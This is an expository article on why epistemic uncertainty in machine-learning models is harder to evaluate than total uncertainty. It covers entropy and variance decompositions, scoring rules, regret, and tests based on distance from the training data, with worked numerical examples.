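# Evaluating epistemic uncertainty: why it is harder than evaluating total uncertainty, and which qualitative tests exist

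## Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A predictive model's total uncertainty is the spread of the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes for one input. It combines aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes themselves, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing their true probabilities. Many machine-learning methods now report epistemic uncertainty as a separate number, which is harder to evaluate than the total. Researchers can compare predictions with observed outcomes, but they cannot observe the true probabilities outside a simulation. They therefore mostly use qualitative tests, which check whether the epistemic estimate changes as expected, for example whether it is low for inputs close to the training data and high for inputs far from it.

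"Aleatoric" means "relating to chance" and "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge". The distinction is old in the study of probability. It became popular in machine learning after a series of papers from 2016 and 2017, according to Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025). One of those papers, Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), describes aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about which model generated the data.

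### Randomness and ignorance

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses roulette to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A player who knows that every pocket of a wheel is equally likely still cannot predict where the ball will land. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and watching more spins does not reduce it. A player who must choose among several wheels without knowing how any of them works also faces epistemic uncertainty, because the probabilities themselves are unknown and can be learned by watching more spins.

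A predictive model is in the second player's position. For an input x, the true conditional distribution p*(y|x) gives the probability of each outcome y. The model has to estimate this distribution from a finite dataset. Any error in the estimate raises the model's expected loss at x above that of the best possible prediction, and the difference is called regret.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) has examples of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from image recognition. Some handwritten digits could be a 1 or a 7 even to a careful human reader, and a photograph of a desk that also shows a monitor and a coffee mug has several correct labels, of which the annotator must pick one. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because collecting more such images only confirms that the labels vary. A driving system trained almost entirely on daylight video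 has epistemic uncertainty when it meets a night scene, and training on night-time footage would reduce it.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the information available to the model. Two classes may overlap when a dataset records one feature but separate cleanly when it also records another, in which case the apparent randomness was due to missing information. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die roll, which is random only for a model that does not track the die's motion in enough detail. They add that some randomness is irreducible under quantum mechanics, such as that of radioactive decay, which no richer model can remove. For most applied problems, though, the division depends on the choice of features and model class, so an evaluator has to fix that choice before asking whether an epistemic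 estimate is right.

### Who needs the separate estimate

Separating epistemic from total uncertainty is most clearly useful to someone who pays for labels. In active learning, the model's own uncertainty determines which inputs people label next. Choosing by total uncertainty can use the whole budget on ambiguous inputs. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a region may have high total uncertainty but almost no epistemic uncertainty, so labels from it teach the model very little. A developer deciding whether to collect more data at all must also consider, on a larger scale, how much the model would learn from it.

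*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) lists other users, including systems that flag inputs unlike the training data, abstain from some predictions, or pass difficult cases to a person. Kendall and Gal cite a fatal crash in May 2016, in which the perception system of an assisted-driving car mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that high uncertainty on that input might have led to a better decision. Not all of these users need the epistemic part by itself. A system that only has to avoid wrong answers has reason to abstain on a coin toss as well as on an unfamiliar input, so total uncertainty is the natural quantity for it.

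### The second-order distribution

A single set of probabilities cannot distinguish chance from ignorance. A model may give heads a probability of 0.5 because the coin is fair, or because the coin has two identical faces and the model has no information about which.

The usual remedy is a second-order distribution, which *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) defines as a distribution over possible predictive distributions. In practice it is often a handful of candidate models, called members, each with its own prediction for the same input. All members output 0.5 for the fair coin, while for the coin with identical faces half output 0 and half output 1. Averaging the members gives the predictive distribution, which is 0.5 for both coins. The average therefore loses the information that the members disagree about the second coin.

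Two formulas turn that disagreement into a number. Regression, where the outcome is a quantity, normally uses variance, and classification normally uses entropy.

### Splitting the variance

Let member k predict a mean μₖ and a variance σₖ² for the outcome at x, and let μ̄ be the average of the K means. The law of total variance then gives

Var(y|x) = (1/K) Σₖ σₖ² + (1/K) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²

By the law of total variance, an ensemble's total variance equals the mean of its members' variances plus the variance of their means. The first term is the aleatoric estimate, because it is the spread that would remain if we knew which member was right. The second is the epistemic estimate, which is zero when all members predict the same mean. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with formalising this use of the law.

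Take an ensemble of five members, each of which predicts a variance of 0.25 everywhere.

| Input | Members' means | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Far from the training data | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |

Near the data the deviations from the average are 0, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. Their squares add up to 0.10, and dividing by five gives 0.02. Far away the squared deviations are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10 and give 2. The average prediction is 2.0 in both rows, so a user who sees only the point prediction has no sign that anything has changed, while the epistemic share of the variance has gone from about 7 per cent to about 89 per cent. (The formula divides by K, as Haußmann and colleagues do. Software that divides by K − 1 would report 0.025 and 2.5, a difference worth checking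 before comparing two methods with small ensembles.)

### Splitting the entropy

Variance makes no sense for unordered classes such as "cat" and "ship". Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, takes its place. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and with logarithms to base 2 it is 1 bit for a fair coin. For K members with predictions p₁ to p_K and average p̄, *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) sets out the decomposition

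H(p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + I

where the left side is total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members is the aleatoric estimate, and I, the mutual information between the outcome and the identity of the member, is the epistemic estimate. Mutual information is the amount by which entropy would fall, on average, if one learned which member was right. It cannot be negative, because averaging distributions never makes them less spread out than they are on average.

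The formula gives the desired result for both coins. Total entropy is 1 bit in each case. If all members are at 0.5, the average entropy is also 1 bit, so mutual information is 0. If half the members are at 0 and half at 1, each has zero entropy, so mutual information is 1 bit. If half are at 0.1 and half at 0.9, each has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which leaves about 0.53 bits of mutual information.

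The two splits are closely related. *Not Just How Much, But Where* shows that, when the members differ little, mutual information is approximately half the sum, over the classes, of the variance of the members' probabilities divided by their mean. The splits give different results when members predict distributions with the same mean but different shapes. If one member predicts a single peak at 0 and another predicts two peaks, at −1 and 1, both means are 0 and the variance formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends the entropy split in regression for this reason.

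*probly* (2026), a work on uncertainty-aware machine learning, calls the entropy split standard practice and notes that it has been criticized. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) collects several objections, including that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance. In the coin example, a second-order distribution spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1 has a mutual information of only about 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit when the members are certain and contradict each other. The same paper prefers the variance of the members' probabilities for each class and reports that this measure avoids the objections. For the coin, however, the variance is 0.083 for the even spread and 0.25 for the contradicting members. If complete ignorance means the even spread, the variance ranks the two cases in the same order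 as mutual information does.

Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that mutual information only estimates what people want from an epistemic score, which is how much uncertainty would actually fall with unlimited new data. The estimate relies on new data simulated by the current model. In very simple models, where exact inference is possible, they compared the estimate with the actual reduction after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and found that the error could be large when there were few observations. A model with little data also simulates future data poorly, and that is just when someone would consult an epistemic score.

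### Methods that produce the estimates

Both formulas take the members as given, and methods differ in how they obtain these members. Several start from a Bayesian neural network, which puts a prior probability distribution on the network's weights and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Computing that posterior exactly is infeasible for all but the simplest networks, so these methods approximate it in different ways.

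- A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which the analyst specifies through a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs go together. For regression with Gaussian noise, its uncertainty after seeing the data follows exactly from matrix algebra.
- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the weights of a Bayesian network by simulating a particle that moves across the posterior. With enough samples the result approaches the true posterior, but every step needs gradients over the full dataset, so researchers use it mainly as a reference.
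- Mean-field variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually Gaussian, that treats all weights as independent, and adjusts it by optimisation until it fits as closely as it can. It tends to cover only one of the many separate regions of good weights, which makes its epistemic estimates too small.
- Monte Carlo dropout uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network, at prediction time as well. Several passes with different units switched off give different predictions, and their spread is the estimate.
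- The Laplace approximation trains one network in the ordinary way and then fits a Gaussian around its final weights, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss there. Practitioners often apply it to the last layer alone, which ignores any uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, that learn from the same data after different random starts. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it the de facto gold standard, with the caution that its lead narrows once the single members are well calibrated.
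- An evidential network outputs the parameters of a second-order distribution directly, in a single pass. Haußmann and colleagues warn that its epistemic output does not always behave like a posterior variance and may fail to vanish even with infinite data.

### Sources of epistemic uncertainty

Haußmann and colleagues distinguish four causes of ignorance about p*(y|x). The first is limited data, since another sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model. The second is randomness in training. The initial weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so even a fixed dataset yields different models. The third is model bias, a systematic gap between what the method learns and the truth, part of which can persist however much data is collected. The fourth is that test inputs may come from different conditions than the training inputs, so that the model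 has to predict outside the region where its training data were informative.

Jiménez and colleagues use a similar list but divide model bias into approximation error and estimation bias. Approximation error arises when no model in the chosen class matches the true function. Estimation bias arises from finite data and from regularisation, which deliberately limits a model's flexibility during training, and it can occur even when the class contains the true function.

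None of the usual estimates covers the whole list. The members of a deep ensemble all learn from one dataset, so their spread reflects the randomness of training but not how the predictions would change with another sample. Bias is a worse problem, because members that share an error agree with one another and their spread misses it. Suppose all five members predict 2.0 at an input where the true mean is 3.0 and the true noise variance is 0.25. The variance of their means is 0. If the networks also learn the noise variance from their own errors, the squared error of 1 pushes that estimate towards 1.25, and the model's error is counted as aleatoric uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues therefore advise treating an epistemic estimate in safety-critical work as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove.

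## Why test labels can score total uncertainty but not its epistemic part

A test set usually has one observed outcome, or label, for each input. These labels are enough to evaluate a model's predictive distribution, and therefore its total uncertainty. They do not determine how much of that uncertainty is epistemic, because two models can have matching predictive distributions on every input and still divide the uncertainty differently.

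### Scoring a predictive distribution

A loss function turns a predicted distribution and an observed label into a number. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. Brier loss is the sum, over the classes, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others. Both are proper scoring rules. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, describe these as losses that give a learner an incentive to predict the true conditional probabilities. Write p for the true distribution at an input, q for the prediction and L(q, y) for the loss. The rule is proper if

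E[L(q, y)] ≥ E[L(p, y)]

for every p and q, where the expectation runs over labels y with distribution p. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p.

The expectation is over all the labels an input could have had, but the test set contains only one label per input. Suppose annotators label an image "cat" with probability 0.9, and two models predict 0.9 and 0.55. If the label is "cat", their log losses are 0.11 and 0.60 nats (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). If the label is something else, the losses are 2.30 and 0.80, so the worse model gets the better score one time in ten. Averaged over the labels, the losses are 0.33 and 0.62. With 1,000 such images and independent labels, the mean difference would be 0.29 nats with a standard error of about 0.02, so the better model would almost always score better.

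The true probability can differ across the 1,000 images. Each label is drawn from p*(y|x) at its own input, so each loss is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected loss at that input. As the test set grows, the mean loss approaches the model's expected loss over the population of inputs.

Calibration tests compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. Among the inputs to which the model gave a probability near 0.7, for example, the event should happen in about 70 per cent. The counterpart in regression is interval coverage, where about 95 per cent of outcomes should fall inside the model's 95 per cent intervals. Good calibration does not guarantee good predictions. If half of the inputs have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, a model that predicts 0.5 everywhere is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.33 for a model that predicts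 the true probabilities.

Labels can also test the size of the total uncertainty directly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that, for a model meant to approximate the true distribution, the predictive entropy is the model's estimate of its expected log loss. A prediction of 0.55 has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and its expected loss in the cat example is 0.62, so the model's total uncertainty is slightly too high. An evaluator can run the same test on any large group of inputs by comparing the average entropy with the average observed loss.

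### Two ensembles with the same score

The two coins from the previous section correspond to two ensembles, A and B. All members of A predict 50/50. In B, half the members predict 100/0 and the other half predict 0/100.

| | Average prediction | Log loss if the label is class 1 | Log loss if the label is class 2 | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
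| Ensemble B | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

All of ensemble A's uncertainty is aleatoric and all of ensemble B's is epistemic, yet they have the same loss on every possible label, because the loss depends only on the average prediction, which is the same for both. A larger test set only adds more pairs of equal losses, so it cannot distinguish them. Calibration cannot either, since it also depends only on the average prediction.

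The same problem arises in regression. If the members' means follow a normal distribution with variance v, and every member predicts normal noise with variance 1 − v, the predictive distribution has variance 1 whatever v is. A model that counts 10 per cent of its variance as epistemic therefore produces the same intervals, coverage and log loss as one that counts 90 per cent. Conformal prediction, which adds prediction sets with guaranteed coverage to any model, does not divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts either, as Jiménez and colleagues note.

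Averaging the losses of the members' separate predictions penalises disagreement, even when the ignorance behind it is entirely justified. Under Brier loss, every member of A has a loss of 0.5 on any label. In B, half the members have a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 2, which averages to 1. B therefore gets the worse score on every label.

A second label for the same input would distinguish A from B, because A assigns probability 0.5 to the two labels matching and B assigns probability 1. But ordinary test sets have only one label per input.

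Researchers have nonetheless used single-label scores as evidence about epistemic uncertainty. Ober and Rasmussen (2019) studied neural linear models, which are networks with a Bayesian treatment of the last layer only. They found that these models could reach a high log-likelihood (the negative of log loss) on test data from regions with little training data, and took this as a sign that the models could distinguish such regions from well-covered ones. In *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Lorsung (2021) replies, crediting Yao and colleagues (2019), that log-likelihood measures how well the predicted spread matches the variation in the outcomes, not whether uncertainty rises where data are scarce. Lorsung also reports that conventionally trained neural linear models were overconfident in sparse regions close to the training data.

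### Regret and the missing reference value

If total uncertainty estimates expected loss, the matching target for epistemic uncertainty is regret. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) writes regret as the true risk minus the Bayes risk. The true risk is the expected loss of the model's prediction under p*(y|x), and the Bayes risk is the expected loss of someone who knew p*(y|x).

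The formulas depend on the loss. The table applies them to the cat example, where the true probability is 0.9 and the prediction is 0.55. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far q is from p.

| Loss | Bayes risk | Regret | True risk = Bayes risk + regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | H(p) | KL(p‖q) | 0.62 = 0.33 + 0.29 nats |
| Brier loss | 1 − Σ p² | Σ (q − p)² | 0.425 = 0.18 + 0.245 |
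| 0/1 loss | 1 − probability of the likeliest class | probability of the likeliest class − probability of the predicted class | 0.1 = 0.1 + 0 |

The 0/1 loss depends only on whether the predicted class is wrong. Its regret is zero here because 0.55 is still enough to choose "cat". For regression with squared loss, the regret is the squared distance between the predicted mean and the true mean.

Regret is zero under log loss exactly when it is zero under Brier loss, but the two losses can rank inputs differently by regret. Predicting 60 per cent for an event with a true probability of 50 per cent gives a regret of 0.020 nats under log loss and 0.020 under Brier loss. Predicting 0.1 per cent for an event with a true probability of 5 per cent gives 0.148 nats under log loss but only 0.005 under Brier loss. An evaluator therefore has to choose a loss before identifying where a model's regret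 is high. On CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with about fifty human labels each, Paplhám and colleagues ranked methods by how well they identified regret, and the rankings under two different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

Each regret formula contains the true probability p, which a single label does not provide. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and the label is "cat", the log loss is 0.60 nats. The regret is 0.29 nats if p is 0.9, and zero if p is 0.55.

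Labels provide some information about regret. The Bayes risk is the same for every model, so it cancels when one model's mean loss is subtracted from another's on the same test set, leaving an estimate of the difference in their average regret. This is useful for choosing between models, but it does not show how large either model's regret is or at which inputs it occurs, which an epistemic estimate is supposed to indicate.

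One workaround is to train a second model to predict the first model's loss, then subtract an estimate of the Bayes risk. Jiménez and colleagues describe this approach as robust to bias in the first model. But its epistemic estimate is only as accurate as the estimate of the Bayes risk, which the evaluator cannot get from single labels either.

An evaluator can also pool the labels of similar inputs and treat their frequency as the true probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that a typical learning problem provides at most one observation per input, unlike a coin that can be tossed repeatedly. To pool labels, the evaluator must assume that the probability barely changes between neighbouring inputs, an assumption that is explicit in decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods. The evaluator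 is then checking one model against another, and the comparison is least reliable where inputs have few neighbours.

### Mutual information as a forecast of regret

A Bayesian model cannot compute its regret, but it can average the regret over the truths that it considers possible. Suppose that member k of an ensemble is right. The log-loss regret of the average prediction p̄ is then KL(pₖ‖p̄). The average over all K members is

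(1/K) Σₖ KL(pₖ‖p̄) = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

and the right-hand side is the mutual information. Paplhám and colleagues give the general form of this identity, together with its counterpart for squared loss, where the expected regret is the variance of the members' means. Mutual information is therefore the model's own forecast of its log-loss regret.

The actual regret depends on the average prediction and the true distribution, so it is the same for ensembles A and B. If the true distribution is 50/50, both have zero regret and A's forecast is right. If it is 100/0, both have a regret of 1 bit and B's forecast is right. If it is 90/10, the regret is 0.53 bits, about halfway between the two forecasts. Knowing p*(y|x) would show which forecast was closer at this input, but no property of the ensembles can.

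The identity assumes that the truth is among the candidates and that the model weights them by its actual posterior. Paplhám and colleagues note that the identity is no longer exact when regret includes the error from a misspecified model. For a deep ensemble or an evidential network, mutual information is therefore at best an approximate forecast of regret.

### The right amount depends on the prior and the training set

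Even an evaluator who knew p*(y|x) would have no single correct value to compare the epistemic estimate with. Bengs and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data or the process that generates them, because it also depends on what the learner assumed beforehand. For example, a more flexible class of models leaves more uncertainty after training on the same data.

A coin example shows how much the prior matters. Suppose ten tosses give five heads. An analyst who started with a uniform prior over the probability of heads has a posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.14. Another analyst, who started with a Beta(50, 50) prior, equivalent to 50 earlier heads and 50 earlier tails, has a posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05. Both updated correctly, and their predictions and losses are identical. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, both standard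 deviations are about 0.005. The prior stops mattering only when there is so much data that hardly any epistemic uncertainty is left.

Regret also depends on the particular training set. Suppose the analyst with the uniform prior tosses a coin that is fair, though the analyst doesn't know this. After five heads in ten tosses, the analyst predicts 0.5 and has no regret. After seven heads, the prediction is 0.67 and the regret is 0.059 nats. The mutual information is 0.040 nats in both cases, because the analyst cannot know which sample was lucky. The regret averaged over all possible samples of ten tosses is 0.039 nats, so the estimate is close to correct on average, even though it is wrong for both of these samples. Outside a simulation, an evaluator has only one training set and would have to train again on fresh data to compare an estimate with the average regret.

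Averaging over many inputs makes up for having only one label per input. It works less well for epistemic estimates, because the errors at all inputs depend on the same training set. An unlucky training set can push a model's predictions in the same wrong direction over a whole region, so a thousand test inputs from that region provide far fewer than a thousand independent checks.

Bias that all members share is even harder to detect. In the earlier example of five networks that all predict 2.0 where the true mean is 3.0, the inflated noise estimate gives a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to 4.2, which contains about 99 per cent of the outcomes. A coverage check would at most suggest that the intervals are a little wide. The epistemic estimate is 0, although the squared-loss regret is 1.

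Jiménez and colleagues produced this failure with a deep ensemble on simulated data. The outcome was sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise with variance x⁴, so for small x the curve oscillates fast and has almost no noise. The ensemble failed to follow the oscillations there. Its aleatoric estimate was too high and its epistemic estimate stayed low, although more knowledge would have helped most in this region.

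### Training an epistemic estimate on labels

The same lack of feedback affects training. Evidential networks learn their second-order distribution Q by minimising a loss that compares it with the observed labels. Bengs and colleagues asked whether any of the usual losses rewards a faithful Q. Their first minimum requirement was that expected uncertainty never rises as the sample grows, and falls at some point. The second was that Q puts all its weight on the true distribution when data are unlimited.

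The simplest candidate averages an ordinary loss over Q, just as the member losses of ensembles A and B were averaged. Log loss and Brier loss are convex, so the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. A learner therefore does best by putting all the weight of Q on one distribution, and *Pitfalls* proves that it will do so at any sample size. After ten tosses with five heads, the best Q under this loss is complete certainty that the coin is fair.

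Published methods try to prevent this collapse by penalizing Q's distance from a flat distribution, with a weight λ that the developer chooses. Two more theorems show that Q is still certain from the start if λ is too small and never becomes certain if λ is too large. The theorems don't cover every value in between, although Bengs and colleagues expect tighter proofs to narrow the gap. Letting λ shrink as the sample grows could avoid both problems, but the developer's schedule would then determine the uncertainty.

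They also simulated a fair coin and a biased coin with a 5 per cent chance of heads, and computed the Q that minimised Brier loss. The table gives the mean entropy of Q over ten runs. Entropy ranges from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (a flat distribution).

| λ | Fair coin, 10 tosses | Fair coin, 1,000 tosses | Fair coin, 100,000 tosses | Biased coin, 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
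| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 9.22 | 5.98 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 | 4.85 |

After 100,000 tosses, an exact posterior from a uniform prior would have an entropy of about 2.7 for the fair coin and about 1.5 for the biased coin, whose probability is easier to estimate precisely. A λ of 0.5 nearly reproduces the first value and a λ of 0.1 nearly reproduces the second, so no setting in the table suits both coins. Bengs and colleagues also read the high entropies at large λ as support for their theorem that Q never becomes certain. The figures are weaker evidence for that, because when λ is 0.1 or more, the entropy keeps falling with the number of tosses, at about the rate of an ordinary posterior.

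These theorems concern particular losses. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, the same three researchers, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), asked more generally whether any loss on labels could be strictly proper for second-order distributions, so that a learner minimises its expected loss only by reporting the Q that it actually believes. They concluded that no such loss seems to exist.

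The same conclusion follows from comparing ensembles A and B. Someone who believes A and someone who believes B both expect labels to split 50/50, so any given report has the same expected loss under either belief. A strictly proper loss would have to make A the better report under belief A and B the better report under belief B, which is impossible if changing the belief doesn't change either report's expected loss.

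The theorems in the 2023 paper also exclude, under either of two conditions on the loss, rules that are proper with ties allowed. This appears too strong, because with two classes the Brier loss of the average prediction satisfies one of the conditions and is proper in that weaker sense, since it gives A and B the same score. For epistemic uncertainty, the strict version is what matters, and the argument from the two ensembles holds without the paper's conditions.

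Later work has mostly extended the criticism. Jiménez and colleagues cite analyses by Meinert and colleagues (2023) and Jürgens and colleagues (2024), who conclude that the penalty largely determines the estimates of evidential methods, so only comparisons between inputs are meaningful. This agreement is not fully independent, because Waegeman co-wrote *Position* and both papers with Bengs.

Minimising log loss plus a single penalty for distance from the prior gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, as *Pitfalls* explains with reference to Bissiri and colleagues (2016), so the result is not an objection to Bayesian inference. However, the posterior's width comes partly from the prior, and labels cannot show that the prior was right.

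No score computed from one label per input can therefore replace the missing reference value. Some researchers instead check for behaviour that any sound estimate should show, such as falling as data accumulate. A method can pass such a check by construction, as the shrinking λ would, so a failure is more informative than a pass. Others create a reference value artificially, by simulating data from a known distribution or collecting many labels for each input. A third group measures whether the estimate is useful in a task, such as choosing which inputs to label, but good performance can have causes other than a correct epistemic estimate.

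## Why epistemic uncertainty is expected to be low near training data and high far from it

Many tests of an epistemic uncertainty estimate compare inputs close to the training data with inputs far from it. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the idea with several classifiers that fit the same small dataset. The classifiers agree where there are data points and disagree in regions without any, where the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

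Some researchers treat this pattern as a requirement. *NOMU* (Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2021), a paper on regression with neural networks, lists five properties that an epistemic estimate should have. Two of them are that uncertainty should be zero at the training inputs when the outcomes contain no noise, and that it should grow with distance from those inputs. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly requires that agents that learn by trial and error have greater epistemic uncertainty in environments very different from the training ones.

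These requirements follow from the definition of epistemic uncertainty only with an added assumption about how the unknown function behaves. The role of this assumption is easiest to see in two models with exact solutions.

### A Gaussian process with one observation

Suppose that, before any data arrive, an unknown function f(x) has mean 0 and variance 1 at every input. Its values at two inputs a distance d apart have covariance exp(−d²/2), so they are nearly equal for close inputs and almost uncorrelated for distant ones. The only observation, y, is f(0) plus noise with variance 0.01.

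The variance of y is then 1.01, and its covariance with f(x) is exp(−x²/2). For jointly normal variables, observing one reduces the variance of the other by their squared covariance divided by the variance of the observed one. This gives

Var(f(x) | y) = 1 − exp(−x²)/1.01

The variance is about 0.01 at x = 0, 0.23 at 0.5, 0.64 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. At x = 3 it is almost 1, the value it would have with no observation.

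With several observations, the posterior variance of f(x) is 1 − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k, where k contains the covariances between f(x) and the function values at the training inputs, K contains the covariances among those values, and σ² is the noise variance. For a fixed kernel, a Gaussian process's epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on where the training inputs are but not on the observed outcomes, which do not appear in the formula.

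The kernel also determines what counts as far. A more general version is exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale. The variance at x = 1 is 0.11 with ℓ = 3 and 0.98 with ℓ = 0.5.

### Linear regression with one observation

Now suppose that the function is a straight line through the origin, f(x) = wx, and that the slope w has prior variance 1. The only observation is at x = 1, again with noise variance 0.01. The inverse of the slope's posterior variance is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101, so

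Var(f(x) | y) = x²/101 ≈ 0.0099x²

At x = 0 the variance is zero, although there are no data there, because every line the model allows passes through the origin. At x = 2, which is equally far from the observation, the variance is 0.04, and at x = 10 it is 0.99. The variance grows with distance from the origin, and the location of the observation affects only its overall scale.

The variance at x = 10 reflects the prior variance of 100 there, although it may look like the expected rise far from the data. The observation reduced the variance by 99 per cent at every input except the origin, where the prior variance was already zero. In the Gaussian process, it reduced the variance by 99 per cent at the observed input but by only 2 per cent at a distance of 2.

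Adding an intercept does not restore the pattern. If the intercept also has prior variance 1 and there are observations at −2 and 2, the variance is 0.010 at each observation and 0.005 halfway between them. The Gaussian process with ℓ = 1 gives 0.96 at the same midpoint.

The two models differ in their prior correlations. An observation reduces uncertainty about another function value only to the extent that the two are correlated under the prior. In the Gaussian process this correlation fades with distance, while in the line through the origin f(1) determines f(10) exactly. Low uncertainty near the data and high uncertainty far away therefore follow from assuming that only nearby inputs have similar outcomes. This assumption is reasonable for many problems but not all. For example, a forecaster can predict next July's daily temperatures better from last July's than from last January's, although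 January is closer in time.

### Distance awareness

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give a more general argument. A classifier learns from one domain of inputs but must predict for all inputs. Outside the training domain, the true conditional distribution could be anything, so they look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. Under Brier loss and log loss, this is the learned prediction inside the domain and equal probabilities for all classes outside it. With two classes, the expected log loss can reach 3.3 bits for a prediction of 0.9 but is never more than 1 bit for a prediction of 0.5.

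To make such predictions, a model must be able to recognise inputs outside the training domain. Liu and colleagues therefore propose a property called distance awareness. Let u(x) be a summary of the predictive distribution that measures uncertainty, such as its entropy or variance. The model is distance aware if

u(x) = v(d(x, X)), with d(x, X) = E‖x − x′‖²

where X is the training domain, v is a monotonic function and the expectation runs over training inputs x′. The norm should be a meaningful distance for the type of data.

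The argument supports high total uncertainty far from the data, but it doesn't necessarily support high epistemic uncertainty. If all members of an ensemble predict 50/50 outside the domain, as in ensemble A of the previous section, the prediction is optimal in the worst case, but the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero.

It also assumes that the training data contain no information about other regions, which is false for the straight line. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, a longer version of the work, acknowledge that equal probabilities are a conservative choice. For example, if a classifier with a "truck" class is given a photograph of a pickup truck, it is still sensible for the prediction to favour "truck".

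The definition averages over training inputs, which causes another problem when the data have a gap. Suppose there are two observations, at −3 and 3. The table compares three distances with the variance of the Gaussian process from the first example.

| Input | Mean squared distance | Mean distance | Distance to nearest observation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0.64 |
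| 3 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 45 | 6 | 3 | 1.00 |

The middle of the gap has a smaller mean squared distance to the data than the observations do. No monotonic function of this distance gives the variances in the last column. Both papers present this kind of Gaussian process as a classic distance-aware model, but here it does not satisfy the 2020 definition. It does not satisfy the 2022 definition either, which replaces the squared distance with the distance itself, because the mean distance is 3 everywhere between the observations while the variance changes.

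In this example, the distance to the nearest observation ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty. It also suits tests that look for high uncertainty in gaps, which Heiss and colleagues explicitly include in their requirement. Even this distance is only an approximate guide, because other observations also affect the uncertainty. An input with an observation at distance 1 on each side has a variance of 0.36, compared with 0.64 with an observation on only one side.

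### Choosing a distance for images and text

The simplest way to measure the distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values. Heiss and colleagues explain why this can be misleading when a network learns to recognise facial expressions. Changing the background colour moves an image far from the original in pixel distance but leaves the expression unchanged. Changing the eyes and mouth affects fewer pixels but matters much more for the prediction, so it should raise the uncertainty more.

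Suppose a greyscale face has 100 × 100 pixels with values from 0 to 1. Changing 6,000 background pixels by 0.3 moves the image a Euclidean distance of √(6,000 × 0.09), or about 23. Changing 200 pixels around the mouth by 0.8 moves it about 11. If a model's epistemic uncertainty increased with pixel distance, it would be higher after the background change, even though that change is harmless.

Text has the same problem. Liu and colleagues (2022) recommend comparing sentences by meaning rather than by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. Inserting "not" is a small edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase may replace nearly every word and preserve it.

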